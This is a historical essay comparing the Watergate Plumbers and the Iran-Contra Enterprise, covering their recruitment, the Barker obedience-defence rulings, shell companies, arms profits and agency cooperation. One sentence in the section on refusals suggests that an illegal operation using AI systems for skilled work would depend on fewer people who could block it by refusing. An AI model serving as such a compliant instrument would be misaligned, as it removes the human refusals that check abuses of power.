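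These are only the main figures. The contra network also relied on fundraisers, a Geneva firm that kept its accounts, and the staff of Southern Air Transport, the Miami charter company that maintained its planes.

### The Plumbers' staff

Ehrlichman gave the unit to Krogh, a 31-year-old he had known for years. Krogh had worked in Ehrlichman's Seattle law firm. He had also babysat the Ehrlichman children, according to *The Plumbers Who Couldn't Fix a Leak* (2023), Washington Monthly's review of the memoir Krogh wrote with his son Matthew. Krogh kept his other White House duties, while Young, a lawyer and one of Henry Kissinger's closest aides, worked for the unit full time. Their secretary, Kathleen Chenow, was 23.

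Krogh and Young needed people who knew undercover work. Krogh called Liddy first, who was clashing with his boss at the Treasury. *Meet the White House Plumbers*, by Laura Dail and Matthew Krogh, says the department was already trying to move him to the White House. Colson brought in Hunt, who had spent a long CIA career mostly running agents in Latin America.

Because nobody on the White House payroll was to enter Fielding's office, the unit needed burglars from outside the government who would take instructions from a White House consultant and keep quiet, and Hunt already knew some.

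### The men from Miami

Hunt looked up Bernard Barker in Miami in April 1971, three months before the Plumbers existed, and met Eugenio Martinez on the same trip. Cuban exiles there still knew Hunt as "Eduardo", the name he had used during the Bay of Pigs operation. The best account of how he recruited the two men is in the opinions of Wilkey and Merhige (1976) in *United States v. Barker*, Barker and Martinez's appeal against their convictions. Hunt gave Barker an unlisted White House telephone number and wrote to him on White House stationery. Barker also visited him in the Executive Office Building, next to the White House.

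In August Hunt came back and asked Barker to become "operational" again, which Barker described at trial as a "very happy thing to us". Hunt said he worked for an organisation at White House level that stood above the FBI and the CIA. He said it existed because Supreme Court decisions had restricted the FBI and the CIA lacked jurisdiction in some matters. Barker then recruited Martinez and Felipe de Diego by telling them the same story.

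Hunt told the men they were after a traitor who was passing secrets to the Soviet Embassy and might be a Soviet agent. There was no evidence that this was true of Ellsberg, whose name the men learned only minutes before they went in. Nobody discussed who had authorised the search.

None of this struck them as odd, because in all their years with the CIA, their superiors had never shown them credentials or put an order in writing. Martinez was still on a CIA retainer, and he asked his case officer about Hunt. The officer replied that Hunt no longer worked for the agency. Martinez already believed that Hunt was genuine, so he assumed this was a cover story and went ahead.

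Nixon may have known little about the Fielding break-in, just as the burglars knew little about its purpose. He told the trial court in 1974 that he had wanted the leaks stopped with the fullest authority the law allowed, but that he first heard of the break-in in March 1973. Krogh, Young, Hunt and Liddy knew both the target and the method.

Hunt relied on the same trust again for Watergate. James McCord, who was arrested with the Miami men, wrote to the trial judge in March 1973 that others might have misled the Cubans into thinking it was a CIA operation, but that he knew "for a fact" it was not (text on Watergate.info). Barker, Martinez, Sturgis and Gonzales had already pleaded guilty. Eight months after their pleas, they tried to withdraw them, saying they had believed national security required their silence. The D.C. Circuit ruled against them in *United States v. Barker* (1975), an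 earlier case with the same name as the Fielding appeal.

### The contra network's veterans and crews

North also found his people through old acquaintances. Casey paired him with Secord in 1984, and Secord brought in people he had worked with before. *The Flow of Funds*, part of the Independent Counsel's final report, traces the connections. Secord and Thomas Clines, a former CIA agent, had worked together in secret operations in Southeast Asia in the 1960s. Secord met Hakim in Iran in the late 1970s, when he was an American official there and Hakim wanted business with the United States.

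Each recruit brought something the NSC staff lacked. Clines knew the owner of a Portuguese arms company, so Secord could buy from it without the two middlemen who had been taking a share of the profits. Richard Gadd had served under Secord in the Air Force and had experience with government contracts for covert work. He organised the air operation and hired Southern Air Transport. Hakim brought in Willard Zucker, an American tax lawyer in Geneva who had handled his money since the mid-1970s. The CIA had people who could do all these jobs, but the Boland Amendment barred it from using them for the contras.

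Some of the people chosen through personal trust also had records that might have made a government employer hesitate to hire them. Investigators had looked into Hakim over possible bribes to Iranian officials, and into Secord over his ties to Edwin Wilson, a former CIA agent serving a life sentence for smuggling arms to Libya, but neither man was prosecuted over this. A company owned by Clines had pleaded guilty to stealing government property, and Secord had supplied the money for its $100,000 fine. Secord seems to have considered the shared past a recommendation, though such a history would normally count against someone seeking control of a secret arms budget.

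The crews came last. *The Enterprise and Its Finances*, another chapter of the Independent Counsel's report, describes an inventory Robert Dutton made in mid-1986, after replacing Gadd as the operation's manager. Dutton listed 25 salaried employees, including managers and flight crews. About 18 people lived in four houses near the Ilopango air base in El Salvador, and a support crew in Miami obtained parts.

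A small Pennsylvania company, Corporate Air Services, managed the crews on site. Much of its money came through a Panamanian company that Southern Air Transport had set up to hide the operation's owners. The airmen knew they were dropping weapons to rebels, but they would have learned little from their paymasters' names about whose operation it was. Thomas Parlow, a Danish shipping agent, was in a similar position. He followed Hakim's telephone instructions on where to send the Enterprise's freighter.

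### What Krogh said about his reasons

Krogh spent much of his later life trying to explain why he had gone along with the Fielding burglary. He wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the leaks were a national security crisis that they had to stop "at all costs". He had noticed the secure telephones and other precautions in the unit's office, but the mission felt too urgent for him to stop and question them.

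Krogh was also frank about his ambition. Nixon had him read the chapter of the president's memoir *Six Crises* about Alger Hiss, a State Department official accused of helping the Soviet Union. Exposing Hiss in 1948 had made Nixon famous as a young congressman, and within four years he was elected vice president. Krogh understood that Nixon was offering him a similar chance. He thought the simplest reason the White House chose him was that he would do his best and "not ask questions".

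Krogh's memoir of repentance, published decades afterwards, calls for some caution, but its main points hold up. He cited national security as his motive when he resigned in May 1973, months before he pleaded guilty and disowned it as a defence, so he did not invent it later. He had little to gain by admitting to ambition. He also conceded that he had pushed Hunt and Liddy hard for aggressive action without fully understanding what it might involve, and that he could have stopped the burglary, so he was more than a loyal subordinate who was swept along.

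Time also reported John Dean's testimony that Krogh had told him the orders for the burglary came "right out of the Oval Office". Nixon denied it, and the prosecutors found no such order. If Dean remembered correctly, Krogh was relying on Nixon's supposed authority much as the Miami men relied on Hunt's. Unlike them, Krogh was a lawyer who worked in the White House and could have asked whether Nixon had given the order.

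The Washington State Supreme Court was unsympathetic to this explanation when it considered Krogh's law licence in 1975. One opinion in *In Re the Disciplinary Proceeding Against Krogh* noted his claim that the prestige of the presidency had blinded him, but found him unfit to practise law whether or not he had known that burglary was wrong. A dissent gave him credit for denouncing the national security defence himself, in what it described as a guilty plea made without a bargain. *Time* had reported that the prosecutor dropped perjury charges in return for the plea, so it was perhaps less selfless than the dissent suggested.

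### Pay and profit

Barker and Martinez seem to have joined the Fielding burglary because they wanted to serve again under a man they admired, against someone they took to be a Soviet agent. Money can't explain it, since they got only their travel and living costs back, plus $100 for lost income.

Pay mattered much more in the contra network. Secord gave Rafael Quintero, a former colleague who handled deliveries in Central America, a monthly salary and a bonus for each successful shipment. Eugene Hasenfus earned about $3,000 a month, judging by the $6,000 in cash that a manager took to his wife for two months' salary while he was a prisoner in Nicaragua. That manager also recalled Dutton saying that the families of the two pilots killed in the crash would each get $60,000. The families never received it, although the Enterprise sent $3,000 to a funeral home to bury one of the pilots.

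Secord, Hakim and Clines took a share of the profits on the arms they sold, and Secord and Hakim hoped for far more. Hakim told Congress that if the United States restored relations with Iran, they expected 3 percent of an arms market worth $15 billion a year, or $450 million annually. The Independent Counsel's office, which had prosecuted both men and so was hardly neutral, concluded that they had attached their business interests to the administration's policy.

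Unlike the businessmen, North was living on a Marine officer's pay and reporting to successive national security advisers. He testified that he thought the president had approved of what he was doing. His belief in the cause was compatible with the businessmen's interest in profit as long as the missile and weapons shipments continued.

### Whether obedience is a defence

In July 1974 a jury convicted Barker and Martinez, along with Ehrlichman and Liddy, of conspiring to violate Fielding's Fourth Amendment rights. Barker and Martinez argued in court that they had honestly believed Hunt had the authority to order the search.

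Criminal law usually excuses mistakes about facts more readily than mistakes about law. A man who takes someone else's coat thinking it is his own is not a thief, but he generally has no defence if he knows whose coat it is and wrongly thinks the law lets him take it. The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, applied this rule strictly. He told the jury that the defendants would be cleared if they honestly believed there was a valid warrant, but not if they believed they didn't need one. Before the trial, Gesell had ruled in *United States v. Ehrlichman* (1974) that a "casual, ill-defined assignment to White House aides" could not justify searching innocent people's homes and offices.

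On 17 May 1976 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to reverse the burglars' convictions and order a new trial. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Judge Malcolm Wilkey compared the burglars to a police officer who searches a house with a warrant that a judge should never have issued. The officer has made a mistake of law, but few courts would convict him for it. Wilkey thought a private citizen who helps an official deserves similar protection, partly because society wants people to help and partly because citizens are badly placed to judge an official's powers. He would protect the citizen only if the facts made it reasonable to rely on the official's apparent authority and there was a plausible legal theory under which the official could have had it.

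Wilkey thought Barker and Martinez could meet both requirements. They knew Hunt as a CIA superior who now worked at the White House. The legal theory was that a president could approve searches without a warrant in foreign intelligence cases, as the Justice Department had maintained for decades. Wilkey also pointed out that the attorney general had just declined to prosecute Richard Helms, a former CIA director, for authorising a different break-in in 1971. He saw no reason for the law to treat two "footsoldiers" more harshly than the head of the agency.

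Judge Robert Merhige wanted a narrower rule, under which a defendant had to rely on a statement of the law from an official whose job included interpreting or enforcing the law in that area. He thought a jury could find that Ehrlichman had at least implied that the burglary was legal on national security grounds, and that Hunt had passed this on.

Judge Harold Leventhal dissented. He wrote that Barker and Martinez had never claimed that Ehrlichman gave them legal advice, or that they believed the president or attorney general had approved the search. They were volunteers with no duty to obey Hunt, and Martinez had admitted knowing that the job might be illegal for a "normal citizen". Leventhal worried most that if recruits could plead that they had trusted an official, officials would find it easier to recruit people for illegal jobs, and the recruits would have less reason to ask whether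 a job was lawful. He thought sympathy belonged in sentencing, where the trial judge had already recognised the men's good intentions by giving them three years' probation.

Merhige replied that an official who knowingly misstates the law is himself guilty, and that a jury can reject a defendant's claim to have trusted the official if the advice was outrageous. That is a fair answer where an official gives honest but mistaken advice, but it works less well for Hunt. As Leventhal noted, Hunt told the men when he recruited them that his organisation existed because the courts had stopped the FBI from doing this sort of work.

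But the same three judges unanimously upheld Ehrlichman's conviction on the same day, though he too said he had believed the search was legal. The D.C. Circuit held that the prosecution had to show only that he had meant to bring about a search that plainly violated Fielding's rights, not that he knew he was breaking the law. The judges upheld the conviction even assuming, for the sake of argument, that a court would have granted a warrant if the unit had applied for one.

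Ehrlichman's rank counted against him. Barker could say he had relied on someone with more knowledge and power, but Ehrlichman was a high official himself and could point to no approval from above. The court compared the instructions Nixon gave him to those of Henry II, the English king whose angry words about Archbishop Thomas Becket led four knights to murder the archbishop.

Later courts have mostly moved away from Wilkey's rule. The Justice Department's *Public Authority Defense*, a page in its manual for prosecutors, says the defence is available only when the official had actual, not just apparent, authority to permit the crime. By that standard, relying on Hunt's word would not be a defence, which removes much of the incentive that worried Leventhal. It also means convicting some people who sincerely believed an official who misled them.

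The D.C. Circuit never chose between Wilkey's test and Merhige's. Emmerich (2025), in *The President Told Me To*, describes how several people charged over the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol cited *Barker* and argued that President Trump had authorised their actions. A trial court rejected the defence because Trump had given no clear authorisation. Emmerich argues that the better reason is that no president has the power to authorise such an attack. Trump then pardoned the defendants, so the appeals court lost its chance to decide.

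### People who refused or left

Very few of the people asked to join seem to have refused. In the court's account of the Fielding burglary, every man Hunt or Barker approached agreed.

One clear refusal delayed the Iran operation by a few weeks at most, because other people had money to lend. In April 1986 Adnan Khashoggi, the financier who advanced the money for Iran's purchases, asked the British businessman Tiny Rowland to invest in the shipment of HAWK parts. Rowland declined. Khashoggi then raised $5 million from a Syrian banker and $10 million from a company backed by two Canadians, and by mid-May the full $15 million was in the Enterprise's account.

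Refusals worked better when they came from someone the planners could not replace. Hoover was able to block the Huston Plan in 1970 because the White House needed the FBI's burglars and feared what he might reveal. Ehrlichman could stop the proposed burglary of Fielding's apartment because Hunt and Liddy were still waiting for his approval. An operation that used AI systems for the skilled work might depend on fewer people who could block it by refusing.

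Krogh is the best example of someone who left without stopping anything. Three days after the Fielding burglary, Liddy showed him photographs of the damage and said he "would have killed if necessary". Krogh was shaken, and his part in the unit's covert work ended that week. His son said Krogh asked for a move to the Department of Transportation in 1972 to get away from it all. Time described his appointment as under secretary there, in January 1973, as a reward from Nixon, and both explanations may well be true.

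Krogh did not report the burglary. Before Jeb Magruder hired Liddy for Nixon's re-election campaign, Krogh warned him only that Liddy would need close supervision.

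## Where the money came from and where it went

The Plumbers cost very little. The White House paid the staff's salaries and hired Hunt as a consultant from 6 July 1971, so most of the unit's costs were paid from a budget that Congress had approved for other purposes. The unit needed private money only for expenses it could not report. North had no such budget for his operations. More than $47.6 million from them went into Swiss bank accounts, none of it appropriated by Congress.

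### The $5,000 for the Fielding burglary

According to the House Judiciary Committee, Colson funded the burglary with $5,000 in cash borrowed from Joseph Baroody, a Washington public relations man, who took it to Krogh at the White House. Krogh gave it to Liddy on 1 September 1971, just before Liddy and Hunt left for Los Angeles. The committee called this "part of the financing", so the burglary may have cost more.

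Colson then had to repay the loan. He asked George Webster, a Washington lawyer, whether any campaign committee was available to receive a contribution, and Webster told him about People United for Good Government. Colson got Associated Milk Producers, a dairy cooperative, to give the committee $5,000. On Colson's instructions, Webster cashed the cheque and kept the money at his office until Baroody came for it.

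The cooperative was a convenient donor because it was already giving so much that one more cheque to a committee with a patriotic name would hardly have stood out. Time's *Milkmen Skimming Off More Cream* reports that in December 1970 the cooperative pledged $2 million to Nixon's re-election. It first paid $10,000 the following March, and three days later the administration announced higher price supports for milk. Nixon's associates set up dummy committees to receive the rest, mostly in amounts under $5,000.

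The borrowed cash kept the White House's name off the burglary, but repaying it involved a lawyer, a campaign committee and a dairy cooperative, none of them connected to Ellsberg. The sum was small enough that any government office could have spent it on travel without much notice.

### Campaign cash and Barker's bank account

Liddy had far more money to spend once he moved to the re-election campaign in December 1971. Haldeman approved a $4,000 pay rise for him, although White House staff who joined the campaign were not supposed to get one. The campaign was already setting money aside for intelligence work. According to a paper written for Haldeman that autumn, an earlier plan, Operation Sandwedge, had received "an initial 50", apparently meaning $50,000.

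Liddy asked for $1 million in January 1972 and $500,000 in February. In March, Mitchell accepted a version with a budget of $250,000 or $300,000. Before June, Hugh Sloan, the treasurer of the campaign's finance committee, had given Liddy about $199,000 in cash with Mitchell's approval. McCord spent about $65,000 of this on bugging equipment and related expenses. Sloan testified that he had asked Maurice Stans, the campaign's finance chairman, what the money was for. Stans, who had discussed it with Mitchell, replied, "I do not want to know and you don't want to know."

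The campaign kept a secret cash fund in a safe in Stans's office. The Washington Post described it in a 1972 series of articles, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprint. About 15 people could draw on the fund without giving receipts. The only record was a sheet of lined ledger paper with their names and the amounts they had taken. Campaign officials destroyed the sheet shortly before 7 April 1972, when a new law began to require detailed accounts of election money. The General Accounting Office, which investigates spending for Congress, later cited the fund as a violation of that law and put the amount at $350,000.

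The Post's unnamed sources said that Magruder and Liddy had each taken more than $50,000. Magruder denied this, and the figure for Liddy, though true, was far below the House committee's $199,000. The articles are probably more reliable on how the fund worked than on how much each person took.

Cheques were harder to use than cash because they had names on them. Five cheques worth $114,000 went through the Miami bank account of Barker's real estate firm in the spring of 1972. One was a cashier's cheque for $25,000 made out to Kenneth Dahlberg, the campaign's Midwest finance chairman. Dahlberg had collected cash in Florida and did not want to carry it to Washington, so he bought the cheque and gave it to the campaign there. The money was probably a gift from Dwayne Andreas, a Minneapolis millionaire who had given the Nixon committee the same amount, according to Time's *The Watergate Report*.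 A Mexico City bank had issued the other four cheques, worth $89,000 in all, to the Mexican lawyer Manuel Ogarrio.

The Post gave conflicting dates for the deposits, but 20 April is more likely because Barker began withdrawing the money on 24 April. He had withdrawn the full $114,000 by 8 May. Adding this sum to Liddy's $199,000 could count the same money twice, since the cash may have gone back to the campaign before Liddy received any of it.

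Barker's account was a poor place to launder the money. Converting the cheques to cash there left a Nixon fundraiser's name in Barker's bank records, and the police arrested Barker less than two months later. Prosecutors said he had withdrawn a large number of $100 bills from the same account, and the police found $100 bills on the burglars.

Some of the money given to the 1972 campaigns was off the books before it reached them. Twelve companies came forward and pleaded guilty to giving corporate funds illegally, according to the Watergate Special Prosecution Force. They also had to disclose the slush funds and bookkeeping methods they had used to hide the gifts. These donors had as much reason as Liddy to prefer untraceable cash.

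### Gifts for the contras

Saudi Arabia was the contras' largest donor while the ban was in force. It gave $1 million a month from mid-1984 and doubled that in 1985, for a total of $32 million, according to *The Enterprise and Its Finances*. At first the money went to Calero, who used part of it to buy weapons through Secord. After the Miami meeting of June 1985, new gifts from foreign governments and private donors went straight into the Enterprise's accounts.

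North raised the private gifts with two professional fundraisers, Carl "Spitz" Channell and Richard Miller. As *The Flow of Funds* explains, wealthy Americans gave to a tax-exempt body, the National Endowment for the Preservation of Liberty, and the fundraisers passed money on to the Enterprise. North briefed the most generous donors privately, and some of them met Reagan. Buying weapons was not a charitable purpose under American tax law, and Channell and Miller later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit tax fraud. When donors deducted these gifts from their taxable income, taxpayers covered part of the cost of weapons that Congress had refused to fund.

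A $10 million gift from Brunei never reached the contras. Elliott Abrams, who ran Latin American affairs at the State Department, asked the sultan's government for it in the summer of 1986. North supplied the number of an Enterprise account in Switzerland, but two digits were in the wrong order, and the money went to a stranger. In an ordinary aid programme, a finance office would have checked the number and quickly noticed that the money was missing. The officials waiting for Brunei's gift could not easily ask a Swiss bank for help without explaining whose account they had meant.

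### The companies and their Swiss accounts

Secord and Hakim had owned a trading company together since 1983, and by 1986 the Enterprise was its entire business. Zucker's firm in Geneva set up companies, moved funds between accounts, handed out cash and kept the books. By late 1986 there were 21 Swiss accounts, 11 in the names of companies and 10 for investments.

Most of the companies existed only on paper. These were the ones that mattered most to the operations:

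| Company | What it did |
|---|---|
| Energy Resources International | Took in $11.3 million, including the contras' first payments for weapons |
| Lake Resources (Panama) | Took in $31.5 million and was the main account from mid-1985 |
| Hyde Park Square | Took in $4.8 million, including Iran's last missile payment |
| Defex S.A. (Liberia) | Hid the mark-up on the contras' weapons |
| Dolmy Business (Panama) | Owned the freighter *Erria* |
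| Amalgamated Commercial Enterprises (Panama) | Paid for planes and crews, with about $1.5 million from the Enterprise |

The first three together took in the $47.6 million. Some of that was Saudi money that Calero had paid for weapons, so it overlaps with the $32 million in gifts. The Enterprise sent $12.2 million to the CIA for missiles and spent $17.6 million on the contras. The Swiss government froze another $7.8 million after the affair became public. That leaves about $10 million for everything else, including transporting the missiles and the partners' own withdrawals.

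Defex S.A., the most ingenious of the companies, had nearly the same name as Defex, a Portuguese arms dealer. The Enterprise bought many of its weapons from the Portuguese firm and resold them to the contras at a higher price. In July 1985 Zucker told his assistant, Roland Farina, that the firm might approach the contras directly, offer them lower prices and tell them how large a commission they had been paying.

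Zucker responded by creating a Liberian company with almost the same name as Defex, the weapons supplier. The Enterprise paid the real Defex for the weapons and paid its own commission to the Liberian company. The Enterprise's bank records then showed payments to "Defex" that nearly matched what the contras had paid, as if all the money had gone to the supplier. More than $3 million passed through the Liberian company's account between July 1985 and August 1986.

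Secord and Hakim also wanted to avoid income tax, which the shell companies helped them do. But Defex S.A. hid their profits from the contras, whom the operation was meant to help. Calero, who might have compared prices, no longer did most of the buying.

### Profits on the contras' weapons

The books that Zucker's firm kept show how much Secord and his partners made on the first three weapons orders, which the firm numbered as phases.

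| Order | Contras paid | Profit | Profit as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, ordered in late 1984 | $2.3 million | $720,400 | 31 percent |
| Phase II, January to March 1985 | $1.235 million | $310,840 | 25 percent |
| Phase III, spring 1985 | $6.407 million | about $1.55 million | 24 percent |

On the first order, the two middlemen, a Canadian arms dealer and a Washington lawyer, took two-thirds of the profit. After Clines replaced them, he got 20 percent, and Secord and Hakim got 40 percent each. The contras gained little from the change, because the partners still kept about a quarter of what the contras paid.

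A profit of a quarter may not be outrageous for smuggling weapons into a war, where a shipment can easily go missing. But after mid-1985 the Enterprise usually had no paying customer, because the donors' money was already in its accounts. The partners took their profits by moving some of this money to themselves. Between February and May 1986, the Enterprise paid the Portuguese firm about $860,000 for weapons, and the partners gave themselves about $550,000 in profits on those shipments.

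They took a profit on a cargo that lost money. In July 1986 the Enterprise paid $3.1 million for weapons and sent them towards Central America on the *Erria*, the Danish freighter it had bought that spring for about $320,000. Hakim had the ship slow down near Bermuda, and Clines then sent it back to Europe, apparently because the Enterprise wanted it for another job involving Iran. Portugal would not let the ship into port. The ship's agent recalled Secord telling Clines to sell the weapons or dump them at sea.

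The buyer was the CIA, which paid $2.1 million through a chain of dealers. CIA officials said they did not learn who had owned the weapons until they read it in a newspaper in January 1987. The Enterprise received only $1.2 million of that payment, so it lost $1.9 million on the cargo, yet the partners split more than $861,000 in "profits". The Enterprise had bought the weapons partly with money from the missile sales to Iran. If that money belonged to the United States, as Walsh argued, the government had paid for part of the cargo twice.

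The partners took about $4.6 million in profits on the contra weapons between April 1985 and September 1986. Secord and Hakim each received $1,557,377 of it. They also took $520,000 each for business ventures, including an arms maker in Colorado and timberland in Washington state, and apparently lost much of it. Smaller sums went to a catfish business and repairs to Secord's plane. Counting cash, the two men took roughly $5.5 million out of the Enterprise. Walsh's investigators could not establish the purpose of about $1.5 million of the cash.

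These figures survived an attempt to obscure them. In 1986 Hakim had Zucker merge the partners' separate profit accounts, and the records he later gave Congress did not identify the payments to himself, Secord and Clines. Farina, who had coded the original receipts, helped Walsh's office rebuild the accounts. Investigators also had 66 pounds of Swiss bank records, which they obtained in November 1987 after a year of court fights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Turn Over Iran-Contra Records to U.S.*

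### The February 1986 missile sale

The Enterprise made far more from Iran than from the contras. In January 1986 North and Secord agreed to sell 4,000 TOW missiles through Ghorbanifar for $10,000 each, starting with 1,000. The Pentagon's price was $3,700 each. North told the Pentagon and the CIA that Secord would get only $6,000 for each missile.

Secord needed the money before he could deliver the missiles, but the Iranians would not pay until the missiles arrived. Khashoggi covered the gap by lending Ghorbanifar $10 million, for which he charged 20 percent. He put up half himself and raised the rest from a wealthy woman in Monte Carlo and a company owned by a Syrian banker. The money reached the Lake Resources account between 7 and 18 February. On 10 and 11 February, $3.7 million of it went to a CIA account, and by 27 February all the missiles had been shipped.

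| | Total | Per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Paid into Lake Resources | $10,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Paid to the CIA for the missiles | $3,700,000 | $3,700 |
| Direct expenses | about $716,000 | about $716 |
| Left with the Enterprise | about $5.6 million | about $5,600 |

If Secord had really charged $6,000, the Enterprise would still have kept about $1.6 million. North's false figure hid the other $4 million.

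Secord and Hakim seem to have known the money was coming. On 6 and 7 February, hours before the first payment arrived, they each took $165,000 out of the Enterprise. The withdrawals did not come right after a weapons shipment to Central America, and Clines got no share.

The other 3,000 missiles were never sold. Had they been sold on the same terms, the full order would have left the Enterprise with about $22 million, nearly as much as the $24 million that Congress had allowed for military support to the contras in the last year before the ban. This makes North's claim that Casey wanted a self-financing organisation for covert operations look more plausible.

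### How much the Enterprise kept, and whose money it was

In the spring North negotiated the sale of HAWK missile parts to Iran. The CIA charged $4.3 million for the parts, plus shipping, and North set Ghorbanifar's price at 3.7 times the CIA's price before shipping. Israel also bought 508 TOW missiles to replace those it had sent to Iran in 1985. In October the Enterprise sold Iran 500 more TOWs for $7,200 each, through new contacts instead of Ghorbanifar.

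| Sales in 1986 | Received | Paid to the United States | Expenses | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: 1,000 TOWs to Iran | $10.0 million | $3.7 million | $0.7 million | $5.6 million |
| May: HAWK parts to Iran, TOWs to Israel | $16.7 million | $6.5 million | about $1.0 million | $9.2 million |
| October: 500 TOWs to Iran | $3.6 million | $2.0 million | under $0.2 million | $1.5 million |
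| Walsh's total | $30.3 million | $12.2 million | $2.1 million | about $16 million |

The separate surpluses add up to slightly more than $16 million because Walsh's expense total is a little higher than the sum of the individual figures.

Walsh maintained that this $16 million belonged to the United States. In his view, Secord was acting as the government's agent rather than buying the missiles to resell, since North was negotiating the prices on behalf of the United States and the president had ordered the sales. An agent can charge a fee, but the CIA usually agrees on one with a go-between in advance, and nobody had done that with Secord. Walsh argued that a reasonable fee would in any case have been less than half the proceeds.

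Secord saw himself as running two operations and moving funds from one to the other. He could also say he had paid the price the CIA asked. But he had the buyer's money before he paid for anything, so he lacked the defense of a merchant who had risked his own money on the missiles. The company Lake Resources later pleaded guilty to stealing government property. No jury decided whether the four men had done the same, because the prosecution had to drop the central charges.

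### Calculating the diversion

North gave different dates, ranging from December 1985 to February 1986, for when the idea of using Iran's money for the contras came up. He attributed it to Ghorbanifar and to Amiram Nir, an Israeli counter-terrorism official. According to the Israelis, North had apparently told their defence officials in New York on 6 December 1985 that he intended to do it. If so, he had the contras in mind before he and Secord agreed on $10,000 a missile. Secord said that North then pressed him to send the money to the contras.

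By that December the Enterprise also had the money left over from the failed HAWK shipment. Israel had paid $1 million for transport, and the only flight cost $127,700. Nobody can match the remainder to a particular purchase for the contras, because it went into the same account as the Enterprise's other money.

Investigators also could not trace the larger sums directly, because donations for the contras and payments for missiles all went into Lake Resources. Walsh's office instead worked out the diversion by subtraction. It estimated that the Enterprise had spent at least $6.7 million on the contras after the direct missile sales began in February 1986. Donors had given it only $3.1 million for that purpose, so the other $3.6 million must have come from the arms sales.

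The true figure was probably at least $1.1 million higher. Walsh counted only what he could have proved at trial, and left out a $200,000 jet, a $500,000 weapons purchase from a dealer who was unavailable to testify, and about $535,000 spent on the *Erria*, which also did other work. The method also assumes that all of the $3.1 million in donations went to the contras. If the partners took some of it as profit, Iran's money must have paid for more of the contras' supplies.

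Even with the extra $1.1 million, the diversion to the contras was less than a third of what the Enterprise kept from the missile sales, but it drew most of the controversy in 1986. It was also less than Secord and Hakim took out for themselves, although their withdrawals covered two years and included money from the contra side.

### What the private money bought

North could set up within months support that Congress had forbidden the CIA to provide. In December 1985 he told Secord to give Gadd a $150,000 operating fund, and the Enterprise wired $100,000 for start-up costs. It later paid about $1.9 million to Southern Air Transport and $550,000 to a company of Gadd's, partly for work on the airstrip in Costa Rica. No committee reviewed the plan or asked for other bids.

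Dutton's inventory of mid-1986 valued the assets at just under $4.1 million. They included two large cargo planes, two smaller ones, the airstrip and its land, spare parts and munitions. Congress was about to restore military aid to the contras, and North and Secord hoped to sell all this to the CIA, although proceeds from the sale of the government's own missiles had partly paid for it. Dutton also offered a lease at $311,500 a month, at which rate the agency would have paid the full value of the assets in just over a year. The CIA accepted neither offer.

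North could move this money quickly and keep Congress out of it, but in return he gave up most of his control over it. *The Flow of Funds* argues that officials' decision to run foreign policy off the books led to the greed and the thefts. This seems right for the Enterprise, where two businessmen held the accounts and nobody had agreed on their pay. The Plumbers' money led to no comparable profiteering, but the sums were much smaller, and the men spending them weren't also selling the goods.

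### The people who were not paid

The missile sales went through several intermediaries, and each raised the price. North charged Ghorbanifar about $15 million for the HAWK parts in May 1986, and Ghorbanifar charged Iran $24 million. In June the Iranians got hold of an American price list and refused to pay Ghorbanifar's price. He received only $4 million from them. He repaid Khashoggi about $8 million of the $18 million he owed him, which included a 20 percent commission.

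Khashoggi and his investors bore the loss, while the Enterprise, which had been paid in advance, kept its profit. By autumn, Khashoggi and others were warning American officials that unpaid investors might expose the sales. In a legal trade, he could have sued over the debt without revealing a state secret.

Israel also had a grievance, because it had expected the profits from the February sale to pay for replacing the TOWs it had sent to Iran in 1985. The sale left the Enterprise with $5.6 million, roughly three times what the replacement missiles cost, but the Israelis said North told them it had raised less than expected and would not cover the cost. Israel eventually paid $1.685 million for the replacements itself.

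The contras were also short of money. In early October 1986 North asked for cheques to pay their overdue grocery bills, and the Enterprise issued three, totalling $200,000. Only one, for $75,000, reached the contras. After the plane crash that led to Hasenfus's capture, Secord had the other two cheques set aside for Hasenfus's legal defence, and Quintero forged a contra representative's signature on one of them.

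The Swiss accounts held enough to settle at least some of these debts. In September, the CIA officer Charles Allen reported Poindexter's estimate that North needed to raise at least $4 million to get Ghorbanifar out of the deals. The accounts still held $7.8 million when the Swiss froze them that winter, and only about $1.5 million of that had come from the October missile sale.

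## What official agencies supplied and refused

The Plumbers and the Enterprise had their own people and money, but neither could manage without the agencies they were avoiding. Hunt wanted false papers and a hidden camera. North needed American missiles, encryption devices and current intelligence on Nicaraguan air defences, none of which he could buy from an arms dealer in Lisbon. Each request went to an official who could have said no. The main ones responded like this:

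| Response | Who | What they knew | Check that applied | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting supply | CIA deputy director, 1971 | A consultant needed a disguise for one interview | Ban on CIA internal-security work | Only after five weeks |
| Acquiescence after protest | CIA psychiatrists, 1971 | The White House wanted a profile of an American | The same ban | No |
| Acquiescence after protest | Defense secretary, 1985–1986 | The missiles were for Iran | Export law and control of the stocks | No |
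| Knowing help | CIA officers in Washington and Central America, 1985–1986 | Planes were taking weapons to the contras | Boland Amendment | No |
| Refusal | State Department aid office, 1986 | A bill included a weapons flight | Humanitarian aid only | For the money, not the flights |
| Refusal | CIA, 1986 | North's network was selling its planes | The agency's choice of what to buy | Yes |

### Disguises and a camera for Hunt

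Around 8 July 1971, Ehrlichman called General Robert Cushman, the CIA's deputy director, to introduce Hunt as a new White House consultant who needed the agency's help. Ehrlichman later testified that he did not remember the call. The House Committee on Armed Services' *Inquiry into the Alleged Involvement of the Central Intelligence Agency* (1973) accepted Cushman's account and concluded that Hunt got the CIA's help only because Ehrlichman had intervened.

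Hunt came to CIA headquarters on 22 July. He told Cushman that he had "quite a highly sensitive mission" to get information from a man whose ideology was uncertain, and that he wanted a disguise and false papers to use once. He mentioned Ehrlichman when it helped his case. Cushman agreed without pressing him for details. Hunt had suggested that they talk privately, but a hidden recorder taped the conversation.

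The man was Clifton DeMott, who was offering information about the Kennedy family. Hunt, wearing an ill-fitting wig, interviewed him at a motel by the airport in Providence, Rhode Island, and learned nothing useful. The interview was a political errand inside the United States, and the 1947 law that created the CIA gave the agency no police or internal-security functions. If Cushman had asked whom Hunt was going to see, he would have had grounds to refuse.

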